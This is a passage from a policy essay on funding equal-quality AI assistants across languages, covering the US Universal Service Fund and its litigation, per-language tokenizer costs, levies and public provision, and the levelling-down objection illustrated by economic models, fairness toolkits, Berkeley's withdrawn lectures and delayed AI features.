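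Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected spending by the revenue that telephone companies expect from interstate and international service to get a percentage called the contribution factor. At a factor of 40 percent, a company with $10 million of such revenue owes $4 million, which it may pass on to its customers. A newcomer that serves only profitable city customers pays the same rate as other companies, so it can't undercut the old company by avoiding the subsidy.

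Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed the FCC its power to raise money. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by nine votes to seven. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Congress had told the FCC to collect "sufficient" contributions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025) explains that Justice Kagan read this word to mean that the FCC must raise enough for the purposes Congress listed, and no more.

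The fund was in trouble again by late 2026. A private company called USAC collects the contributions and pays out the money. On 15 October 2026, Clement and two colleagues on the Fifth Circuit held that the FCC had broken a federal law by creating USAC without Congress's specific permission. The ruling cancelled the contribution factor for one past quarter, but Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, point out that its reasoning threatens USAC, which has run the fund for nearly thirty years. Consumer groups plan to challenge the decision.

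Funding is a more basic problem. The FCC proposed a contribution factor of 38.1 percent for the last quarter of 2025. The factor was 42 percent a year later (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*) and 48.3 percent for the first quarter of 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). The fund's projected need for the last quarter of 2025 was $2.25 billion, which implies about $5.9 billion of revenue to charge. If the need is the same, a factor of 48.3 percent implies less than $4.7 billion.

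The fund now helps build rural broadband networks, but it still raises its money from voice service. Watermeier (2026), a Nebraska utility regulator, told a Senate subcommittee in *Intelligent Networks* that AI is adding to the demand on these networks while surcharges on voice service support them. Westling (2026), in *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World*, wants Congress to overhaul the funding model. An open subsidy can survive competition among the companies that pay into it, but it still runs short if customers move to services that don't pay into it.

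### Whether other customers should pay

One argument for these subsidies is that everyone gains when more people join a network. When the hundred-and-first household gets a telephone, each of the other hundred gains someone to call. The new household considers only its own benefit when it decides whether the line is worth the price, so a subsidy from the others can leave all of them better off.

Supporters also appeal to equal citizenship, an argument that doesn't depend on the payers getting anything back. People need the post and the telephone to deal with courts, tax offices and hospitals, and a country that expects the same duties from everyone has some reason to give everyone the same means to carry them out.

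The legal scholar Richard Posner gave opponents a useful phrase in 1971, when he described overcharging some customers to subsidize others as "taxation by regulation". A legislature that wants cheap rural telephones could raise a tax and spend the money openly. A regulator can get much the same result by making the telephone company overcharge city callers and undercharge rural ones, but then nobody votes on the amount. The high prices also discourage calls that would cost the company almost nothing to carry.

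The burden can also fall on the wrong people. The contribution factor is the same for a cleaner's long-distance charges as for a banker's, and High Cost support depends on where a line runs, not on the customer's income. A cleaner in Chicago may therefore help pay for the line to a banker's holiday home in Montana. Lifeline corrects some of this by supporting only people with low incomes.

The network argument is weak for AI assistants. An English speaker's assistant doesn't become much more useful because a Yoruba speaker starts using one, except perhaps through the data that extra users provide. The citizenship argument could become stronger, especially if governments start to offer tax or benefits advice through assistants.

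### What a language costs in tokens

Most AI companies charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers build the tokenizer by finding the most frequent character sequences in a large sample of text and making each one a token. Because much of the sample is usually English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages break into several.

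Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages. With the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and GPT-5, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Punjabi 2.62 times, Odia 5.01 times, and Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, 13.7 times. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found ratios from 1.35 for Hausa to 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for text in the West African N'Ko script. These ratios compare tokens per word, so they only roughly describe the cost of the same content.

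Suppose a reply takes 400 tokens in English and 1,000 in another language, which is close to the ratio for Punjabi. The table shows what 1,000 such replies cost at the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and, for Luna, in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It assumes the newer models split text about the same way as GPT-5.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | 1,000 replies in English | 1,000 replies in the other language |
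|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | $0.48 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $4 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $16 | $40 |

The reply also takes about 2.5 times as long to generate, and less of the conversation fits into the model's memory. Long conversations widen the cost gap further, because many apps send the whole exchange to the model at every turn. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) simulated this for French, using a Google model whose price per token doubles once a request passes 200,000 tokens. The French conversation reached that point at the 29th turn and the English one at the 41st. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French needed only 1.41 times as many tokens.

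A regulator can't compare companies by price per token, because their tokenizers split even the same English text into different numbers of tokens. Serval found that recent Claude models split an English test text into about 84,000 tokens, compared with about 52,000 for OpenAI's tokenizer. At the same price per token, processing that text with Claude would cost about 60 percent more.

### Costs a provider can avoid

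An AI company can reduce the extra cost of serving some languages by building a better tokenizer, whereas an electricity company can't change the terrain that makes some homes expensive to reach. A tokenizer made by Sarvam, an Indian AI company, needs 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, and 1.81 times as many for Santali. Google's open Gemma 4 cuts the ratio for Amharic from 7.36 to 2.47. Burkert and colleagues found that the choice of tokenizer alone could change the cost of a language four- to sixfold.

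Some of this improvement is cheap. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of English and French. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the mixture contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of the text was French. Raising the French share to three-quarters reduced French token counts by only another 2.3 percent and increased English counts by 3.8 percent. Changing the tokenizer of a finished model requires retraining at least part of the model, so the natural time for a provider to make the change is when it develops its next one.

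A subsidy for every extra token would reward the provider whose tokenizer is worst. It would also miss some of the people with the worst service, because the languages that need the most tokens aren't always the ones a model handles badly. Among the 15 African languages for which Somide had both token counts and GPT-4o accuracy scores, the two were almost unrelated. Wolof needed relatively few tokens but had the lowest scores.

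New telephone companies took the customers who were cheap to serve, whereas a specialist AI company can go after those who are expensive for the large providers to serve. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer service assistant handling 100,000 conversations in Odia would cost about 283,600 rupees a month with GPT-4o and 5,100 rupees with Sarvam's largest model. Most of that difference comes from Sarvam's lower price per token, and the estimate ignores the quality of the answers. Even so, Odia speakers may be better off with a specialist than with subsidised access to a general assistant.

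### Who pays now

A business that buys API access pays for the extra tokens that Punjabi text uses, and either charges its Punjabi-speaking customers more or accepts a smaller profit. With a subscription, Punjabi and English speakers pay the same $20 a month.

This is not necessarily a cross-subsidy. If each of them gets 300 replies a month from a model priced like GPT-6.2 Sol, the replies cost $1.20 in English and $3 in Punjabi. Both subscribers cover the cost they add, and the Punjabi speaker contributes a little less to shared costs such as training. Even in Santali, the replies would cost about $16.50. Long questions, earlier conversation and the reasoning a model does before it answers would raise these figures, so a heavy user of any language could cost more than she pays. But for typical subscribers in most languages, a provider could offer equal usage limits without charging anyone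 above the stand-alone cost.

Fixed costs are different because a small group of subscribers may not cover them. Suppose a provider spends $5 million a year to commission text, hire reviewers and run tests for a language with 20,000 subscribers. Those subscribers pay $4.8 million a year in total, so other customers must cover the rest, as well as the cost of running the model. With 200,000 subscribers, their fees would easily cover all these costs. As with the island, a regulator has to look at the whole group of speakers, because each speaker may seem profitable individually.

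Subscribers, businesses that buy API access, investors and, increasingly, advertisers cover the cost of serving free users. The largest companies can also use profits from older businesses, and Brookings argues that the monopoly profits of online platforms financed the development of AI. Running a small model is cheap. At Luna's price, 300 replies a month cost about 14 cents in English and 36 cents in the other language, so one $20 subscription would cover the replies of more than 50 free users even in the costlier language.

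None of these sources is secure. Investors eventually want a return. Poor people are the least able to buy a subscription, and advertisers usually pay less to reach them, so a company that relies on advertising has less reason to spend money on languages whose speakers are mostly poor.

### An internal subsidy

The simplest way to fund an equal quality duty is to require each provider to pay for its own compliance, so that no agency has to collect or distribute money. The provider then bears the cost of a bad tokenizer and has a reason to fix it.

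Telephone history suggests that competition would prevent a company from charging some users more to fund equal service for others, but the risk depends on how much of the cost is shared. Suppose it costs 95 to offer an assistant only in English, 90 to offer it only in Hindi and 100 to offer both, because most of the money goes into training one model. Adding Hindi to the English service costs only 5, so Hindi speakers need to pay only that much, and English speakers could pay up to 95 before a rival with the same costs could profitably attract them.

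Open-weight models weaken this protection. A rival that downloads a finished model avoids most of the training cost and might serve English speakers for 40. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) lists October 2026 prices from $0.60 per million output tokens for a DeepSeek model to $50 for GPT-6 Astra. These models differ in ability, but a customer with simple needs may not care. The pressure on profits that Brookings reports would leave less money for unprofitable languages. Google, unlike a smaller company, could still draw on its other businesses, so an expensive duty might strengthen the largest providers.

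### A levy

A fund would spread the cost among all providers. For example, a levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of industry revenue would raise $100 million a year for neglected languages. An English-only company would pay too, so it couldn't gain an advantage by ignoring speakers of other languages.

The Universal Service Fund suggests how to design such a levy. Congress should state the levy's purposes and limits, since the Supreme Court accepted a levy for which Congress had done so. Congress should also name the body that runs it, since the Fifth Circuit rejected an administrator that Congress hadn't authorised. The levy should cover advertising and business sales as well as subscriptions. If it covered only subscriptions, companies could shift their revenue to other sources, and the rate would rise, as it has for telephone users.

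The fund should pay for results rather than reimburse spending. It could offer a fixed sum to any company, including a specialist like Sarvam, whose assistant reaches a set accuracy in Odia. A company with an efficient tokenizer would keep the savings. Choosing the languages and checking the results would be the hard part, because companies would have money at stake in both.

The main objection to a levy is that it taxes a product many people use for free or cheaply, when better models may soon reduce the problem the levy is meant to solve. Ending the fund after five years unless Congress renewed it would partly answer this objection, but companies might hesitate to hire reviewers for a language if the money could stop.

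### Public provision

Governments could instead pay from general taxes. They could give people with low incomes a monthly discount on an assistant of their choice, as Lifeline does for telephones, or run a public assistant for languages that companies neglect. Income taxes usually take a larger share from the rich than a surcharge on bills does, and legislators have to vote on the amount.

A government that runs a public assistant might be tempted to control what it says about politics, and might struggle to keep up with models that companies replace every few months. Speakers of small languages could end up with an official assistant that is years behind the commercial ones, and so still get lower quality than other users.

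The case for public funding is stronger when the money pays for text. Once someone has commissioned and published a large collection of good Dzongkha writing, every developer can train on it. Each company is therefore reluctant to pay for a collection that would also benefit its rivals. If a company kept its collection secret, its rivals would have to hire people to duplicate the work. A government can publish the text for everyone, including the developers of open-weight models. Bhutan has the most reason to do this but has far less money than the United States, so an international fund might have to help.

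## Whether equal quality lowers quality for everyone

A company can satisfy a pure equality rule by raising its worst service or by lowering its best. Opponents of an equal quality duty fear that companies would lower their best service because that is cheaper. Philosophers call this levelling down when it makes the better-served users worse off and nobody better off. But companies sometimes hold quality down without any duty, so the effect of a duty has to be compared with what they would do anyway.

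### Why a company sells a worse version

Suppose a company with no rivals sells an assistant to a programmer and a student. Each unit of quality is worth $3 to the programmer and $2 to the student, and supplying quality q to one customer costs q²/2 dollars. At quality q, an extra unit costs about q dollars, so the ideal quality is 3 for the programmer and 2 for the student.

The company can't tell which customer is which. If it sold quality 3 for $9 and quality 2 for $4, the programmer would buy the cheaper version, which is worth $6 to him, and gain $2. To sell him the better version, the company would have to cut its price to $7, leaving a profit of $4.50. It earns more by making the cheap version worse. If that version has quality 1 and sells for $2, the programmer gains only $1 by choosing it, so the company can charge him $8 for quality 3 and raise its profit to $5.

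*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyses the general problem. In its model, a monopolist offers the keenest buyers the ideal quality and everyone else too low a quality. The table shows what happens if a regulator intervenes. Total benefit is the service's value to buyers minus the cost of supplying it.

| Rule | Programmer | Student | Profit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
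| Two versions allowed | Quality 3 for $8 | Quality 1 for $2 | $5 | $6 |
| One quality only | Quality 3 for $9 | Nothing | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| One quality, and both must be served | Quality 2 for $4 | Quality 2 for $4 | $4 | $6 |

If the regulator requires a single quality without requiring the company to serve both customers, the student loses the assistant. If the company must also serve both, the programmer's quality falls by a third and the student's doubles. A fall in the best quality doesn't always hurt the people who had it, though. The programmer ends up better off because his price halves, so he gets $6 of value for $4 instead of $9 of value for $8.

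The two totals of $6 are equal only because there is one customer of each kind. With two students for every programmer, two versions produce a total of $8.25 and a single quality produces $8. With two programmers for every student, the company would stop serving the student if it could, and a single quality produces the higher total, $10 compared with $9. Most users of AI assistants don't pay for them, which suggests that banning service tiers would do more harm than good. A duty that allows any tier on public sale, like the Vanderbilt draft, avoids this problem.

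### Damaged goods

The cheap version in the example costs less to supply, but companies sometimes reduce quality even when this saves them nothing. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) calls this deliberate damage. Its best-known example is a cheaper version of an IBM laser printer, identical except that IBM added instructions that made it pause, halving its speed. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes how Sharp hid one of the controls on a DVD player to sell it as a cheaper model.

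Selling a deliberately worsened version of a product alongside the original can leave every customer at least as well off. Suppose a fast printer is worth $10 to an office and $4 to a household, and costs almost nothing to make. The company earns more by selling only to the office for $10 than by selling to both for $4 each. If it also makes a slowed version, worth $5 to the office and $3.50 to the household, it can sell that version to the household for $3.50. It must then lower the fast printer's price to $8.50 to keep the office from buying the slow one. The company earns $12 instead of $10, the office saves $1.50, and the household gets a printer at a price it is willing to pay. Under a rule against worsening products, the company would again sell only to the office, and the household would have no printer.

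Slowing a product to sell upgrades works because slowness bothers office customers more than others. McAfee shows that damaging a product isn't profitable if it reduces the value by the same proportion for everyone. An AI provider that wants people to upgrade therefore has reason to limit what heavy users care about most. For example, a cap on long coding sessions matters a great deal to a programmer but hardly affects someone who asks for recipes.

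Software is especially easy to degrade. *Screening in Digital Monopolies*, by Dall'Ara and Sartori, studies products whose only real cost is developing the best version, because copying or degrading it is free. It finds that a monopolist invests too little in the best version and gives some buyers a degraded one. Competition reduces the degrading but makes the underinvestment worse. A duty that further reduced what a company could earn from its best customers might therefore slow the development of better models, which all users eventually get.

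AI assistants are only partly like this. Training a model is a one-off cost, but a large model also costs more than a small one every time it answers. So giving free users the largest model would be expensive, while lifting a restriction on a feature that costs nothing to run would not. A regulator reviewing service tiers could ask the provider how much money each restriction saves. A restriction that saves nothing isn't necessarily unfair, as the printer shows, but the provider couldn't use cost to justify it.

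### Price caps and quality

Quality can also slip for everyone when a regulator limits what a company charges but not how well it serves. Many regulators have used a price cap, which sets next year's price by a formula:

p₁ = p₀ × (1 + RPI − x)

Here p₀ is this year's price, RPI is inflation and x is the yearly saving the regulator expects. If inflation is 3 percent and x is 2 percent, the price may rise by 1 percent. The company keeps any further savings until the regulator resets the price, typically after five years. It profits from finding better ways to work, but also from failing to trim the trees beside its power lines. The economist Paul Joskow argued in 2008 that the more strongly a scheme rewards cutting costs, the more incentive companies have to cut quality.

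Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka tested this on American electricity companies between 1993 and 1999, when some states were replacing older regulation with price caps and similar schemes. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that reliability got worse where the new schemes lacked quality controls, and improved where they included quality standards backed by rewards or penalties. An equal quality duty alone wouldn't have prevented the decline, because a company could meet it while power cuts got equally longer for all its customers.

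In Britain, the number and length of power cuts fell after 1990 despite price caps. In *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, Joskow thinks this is probably because the regulator also adopted quality standards. The 2004 rules put about 4 percent of a company's revenue at risk for poor service, but he writes that "nobody really knows" whether that was the right amount.

The British incentives may have been too weak. *Estimating Marginal Cost of Quality Improvements* (Jamasb, Orea and Pollitt, 2010) compared the estimated cost to companies of reducing power cuts with what customers would pay to avoid them. It found that improvements between 1995 and 2003 gave customers only 30 percent of the possible benefit.

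Evidence from other countries also favours standards. Weiss and colleagues studied 143 electricity companies in nine Latin American and Caribbean countries. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average time customers spent without power fell by 40 percent and the number of power cuts by 45 percent. Some of this might have happened anyway, but the researchers still estimated that the incentives had a significant effect. *The effects of network regulation on electricity supply security* (Schmidthaler and colleagues, 2015) compared 27 countries and found that rules that took account of quality reduced yearly outage time by 16 percent more than rules that rewarded only efficiency.

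Electricity companies can't easily abandon their customers, though. Where companies can leave, a minimum standard may reduce supply. V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found in 2011 that stricter American rules for child care centres raised quality, mainly in richer areas, but reduced the number of centres, mainly in poorer ones. AI providers are more like child care centres, since they can stop offering a language or leave a country.

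Price pressure could also lower quality among companies that build on AI models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two companies that pay a provider to fine-tune its model (retrain it on their own data) and then sell competing products. Policies that push their prices down can give them less reason to pay for fine-tuning, so quality falls. In the model, these policies help consumers only when computing or preparing the data is expensive, while policies that make companies compete on quality, such as requiring truthful information about it, always help consumers but reduce the two companies' profits. This is theory, but it favours publishing each assistant's results over limiting its price.

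### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers ask whether equality has any value when it helps nobody. In the 1990s, Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of the objection that it doesn't. In his example, some people can see and others are blind. If everyone lost their sight, there would be more equality. Parfit found it hard to believe that this would be an improvement in any way, but someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems to have to accept that it would be in at least one way, although it would be terrible for some people and good for no one.

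Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion. He thinks a change can be better in one respect without being better for anyone, just as many people think it good for a murderer to be punished even if nobody benefits. An egalitarian who also cares about well-being can still say that blinding people would be wrong overall. On this view, equality is still a value, but it is a poor guide for a regulator on its own.

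Others give up equality as the aim. Those who hold what Parfit called the priority view think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They would prioritize improving an assistant in Yoruba over a similar improvement in English, but would see no gain in making it worse in English. Sufficientarians think the aim should be for everyone to have enough, so they support a guaranteed minimum and do not object to differences above it.

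Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift point out that lowering what the best off have can sometimes help the worst off, because the value of some goods depends on what other people have. If applicants for the same job all use an assistant to write their letters, and it works much better for English speakers, everyone else's chances fall. Removing that advantage would give the others a fairer chance, so it wouldn't be pure levelling down. But this argument doesn't apply to most uses of an assistant, such as asking about a medicine, where a correct answer is just as useful if someone else gets one too.

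Levelling down can also be an insult. After courts ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public facilities, the city closed its swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld the closure by five votes to four, partly because the city had denied the pools to everyone alike. Black residents could still easily see that the city had closed the pools to avoid integrating them.

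### Fairness rules in machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that software developers routinely level down. Many methods for making AI systems fairer aim to shrink the gap between groups on some measure while keeping the system as accurate as possible overall.

Their main example is a system that predicts who will get lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop the disease, and the system identifies 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white ones. Its developers can set it to classify doubtful cases among Black patients as high risk. It then identifies 70, but more healthy people are sent for scans. If identifying more would cause too many false alarms, a gap of ten remains. The developers could close it by reclassifying ten of the 80 white patients as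 low risk. Those ten would miss early treatment, and no Black patient would benefit.

A program might lower one group's detection rate to match another's, which no sensible doctor would do. A rule requiring equal detection rates doesn't specify what the rate should be, so the program looks for the shared rate that reduces accuracy least. It usually reaches that rate by changing its decisions on doubtful cases in both groups, which raises detection in one and lowers it in the other.

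Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In their tests, the gap between men and women closed partly because results for the better-off group got worse. The usual reports give only the size of the gap, so they wouldn't have shown this. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group.

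However, a loss to the better-off group isn't levelling down if it produces a gain for the worse-off group. If a hospital can scan only 1,000 people, offering more scans to Black patients means offering fewer to white patients, and the Black patients benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues limit their criticism to losses that don't produce such gains.

Both kinds of loss occur with AI assistants. If a provider's engineers spend a month on Hindi search instead of English search, English search improves more slowly, but Hindi speakers benefit. If the provider instead sends English questions to a smaller model to match its results in Hindi, it saves money but helps no users. Its English-speaking customers would normally switch to a competitor, but if the same rule bound every provider, competitors might also lower their English quality, leaving those customers with no better option.

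### Berkeley's free lectures

The University of California, Berkeley, used to publish thousands of recorded lectures free online. Two employees of Gallaudet University, which teaches deaf and hard-of-hearing students, complained that many had no usable captions. In August 2016 the US Justice Department found that much of Berkeley's free online material broke the Americans with Disabilities Act. Some videos had only automatic captions full of mistakes, and some documents didn't work with software that reads text aloud to blind people.

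The Act excuses a public university from changes that would be an undue burden, but Berkeley chose not to fix the old recordings. In March 2017 it began putting more than 20,000 video and audio files behind a login for students and staff. This took the lectures away from hearing members of the public without making them accessible to deaf people. A company called LBRY copied about 20,000 of the files before they were restricted and then put them back online, without better captions.

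The case is the clearest real example of levelling down in this field, though the law wasn't the only cause. Berkeley said it also wanted to stop people from reusing lecturers' work for profit. It had already stopped publishing new recordings of this kind in 2015 to save money.

After years of dispute, Berkeley and the Justice Department agreed to a settlement in November 2022, which a court then approved. Berkeley promised to make all its future online content accessible, along with the great majority of what was still public, and to hire an independent auditor. So the law eventually produced better service for disabled people, but it didn't require Berkeley to republish the old lectures.

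Berkeley could withdraw the recordings easily because it earned nothing from them and had no duty to publish them. A company that offers a free AI assistant in a language with few speakers is in a similar position. If a regulator demanded the same accuracy as in English, the company's cheapest response might be to have the assistant reply that it doesn't support the language.

### AI features delayed or withdrawn

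The European Union's Digital Markets Act contains something close to a parity rule, which requires Apple to give other companies' devices and apps effective access to the same iPhone features that its own products use. In June 2024 Apple said that because of the Act, it would hold back three new features in the EU. One was Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools, which reached European iPhones the following spring. In September 2025 Apple released a feature that translates conversations through its AirPods earphones, but users in the EU didn't get it until December. Apple said it needed the time to make the feature work with other companies' products.

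These delays show that a company may respond to a parity rule by withholding a feature from everyone in the region, as opponents predict, but not that Apple had to do so. Apple was campaigning against the Act and stood to gain from making it look harmful. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the 2024 decision as an admission that Apple was shutting out competitors. The translation feature was only three months late, and European users may benefit overall if other companies can now build similar products.

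Companies have also withdrawn services for reasons unrelated to equality. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023 after the privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data.

Equalising groups can also make an AI system less accurate even when no regulator is involved. Google had adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a variety of people, because earlier systems tended to depict doctors, for example, as white men. In February 2024 users found that it also drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google stopped it from drawing people and began restoring that ability six months later, starting with paying customers.

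In 2020 a Facebook team led by Alexis Conneau found that a model of fixed size got worse on average when it had to learn more languages, which the team called the curse of multilinguality. Accuracy on a test of reading comprehension fell from 71.8 percent for a model trained on 7 languages to 67.7 percent for one trained on 100. Making the model bigger reduced the problem, and today's models are far bigger. Anthropic's best models have nearly closed the gap between their Yoruba and English exam scores while also improving greatly in English. There is therefore little sign that serving small languages well makes the largest models worse for English speakers, though the trade-off may still matter for small, cheap models.

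### Designs that limit the risk

A floor, or guaranteed minimum, does not lower the quality of the best service. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example allows two versions but requires a quality of at least 1.5. The student's quality rises from 1 to 1.5, the programmer keeps quality 3 and pays $7.50 instead of $8, and total benefit rises from $6 to about $6.38. This is better than either equal quality or no rule. But if the floor is higher than 2, the company earns more by dropping the student, and it will do so unless it also has a duty to serve her.

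Mittelstadt and colleagues propose the same remedy for machine learning and call it minimum rate constraints. Developers of the cancer system would have to detect at least a set share of cases in every group, so they would have no reason to miss more cases among white patients.

**Bans on worsening service.** A law that requires equal service can forbid companies to comply by lowering their best service. The US Equal Pay Act of 1963 has a similar rule for wages. An employer that pays women less than men for equal work can't comply by cutting anyone's pay, so it has to raise the women's.

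Such a ban is harder to apply to AI assistants, because almost every new model is worse at something. A strict version would stop providers from replacing old models. It might also make them cautious about offering a generous free service, since they couldn't reduce it later. A narrower version, modeled on the Equal Pay Act, would forbid only reductions made to comply with the equal-quality duty. To enforce this, a regulator could presume that a large fall in quality for the best-served group just before a compliance deadline was made to comply, unless the provider gave another reason.

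**Deadlines for closing gaps.** Berkeley might have kept its old lectures online if it had been given several years to caption them, starting with the most watched. The 2022 settlement took a similarly gradual approach, but Berkeley had already taken the lectures down.

The effect of a deadline also depends on whether it applies to the gap between languages or to quality in the worse-served language. Suppose an assistant answers 90 percent of news questions correctly in English and 79 percent in Hindi, and its provider has a new model that would score 95 and 85. Both groups would gain, but the gap would shrink only from 11 points to 10. If the law required a gap of no more than 8 points by the deadline, the provider would have to delay the model or make it worse in English. A deadline for reaching 85 percent in Hindi would let the provider release the model immediately. As with any minimum,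 the regulator would have to raise the target as models improve.

**Exemptions for new features.** If a provider must offer a feature equally well in every language from the first day, it may have to delay the launch until the feature works in the most difficult language. A temporary exemption would let the provider start with the languages in which the feature already works and learn from early users, which could make later versions better for everyone else.

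A provider could prolong an exemption for new features indefinitely by continuing to call a feature new. Google called Gmail a test version for more than five years, by which time tens of millions of people were using it. An exemption should therefore last for a fixed period, such as a year from the day the provider first offers the feature to the public, whatever the provider calls it. The exemption should end sooner if the provider starts charging for the feature in a language where it works badly.
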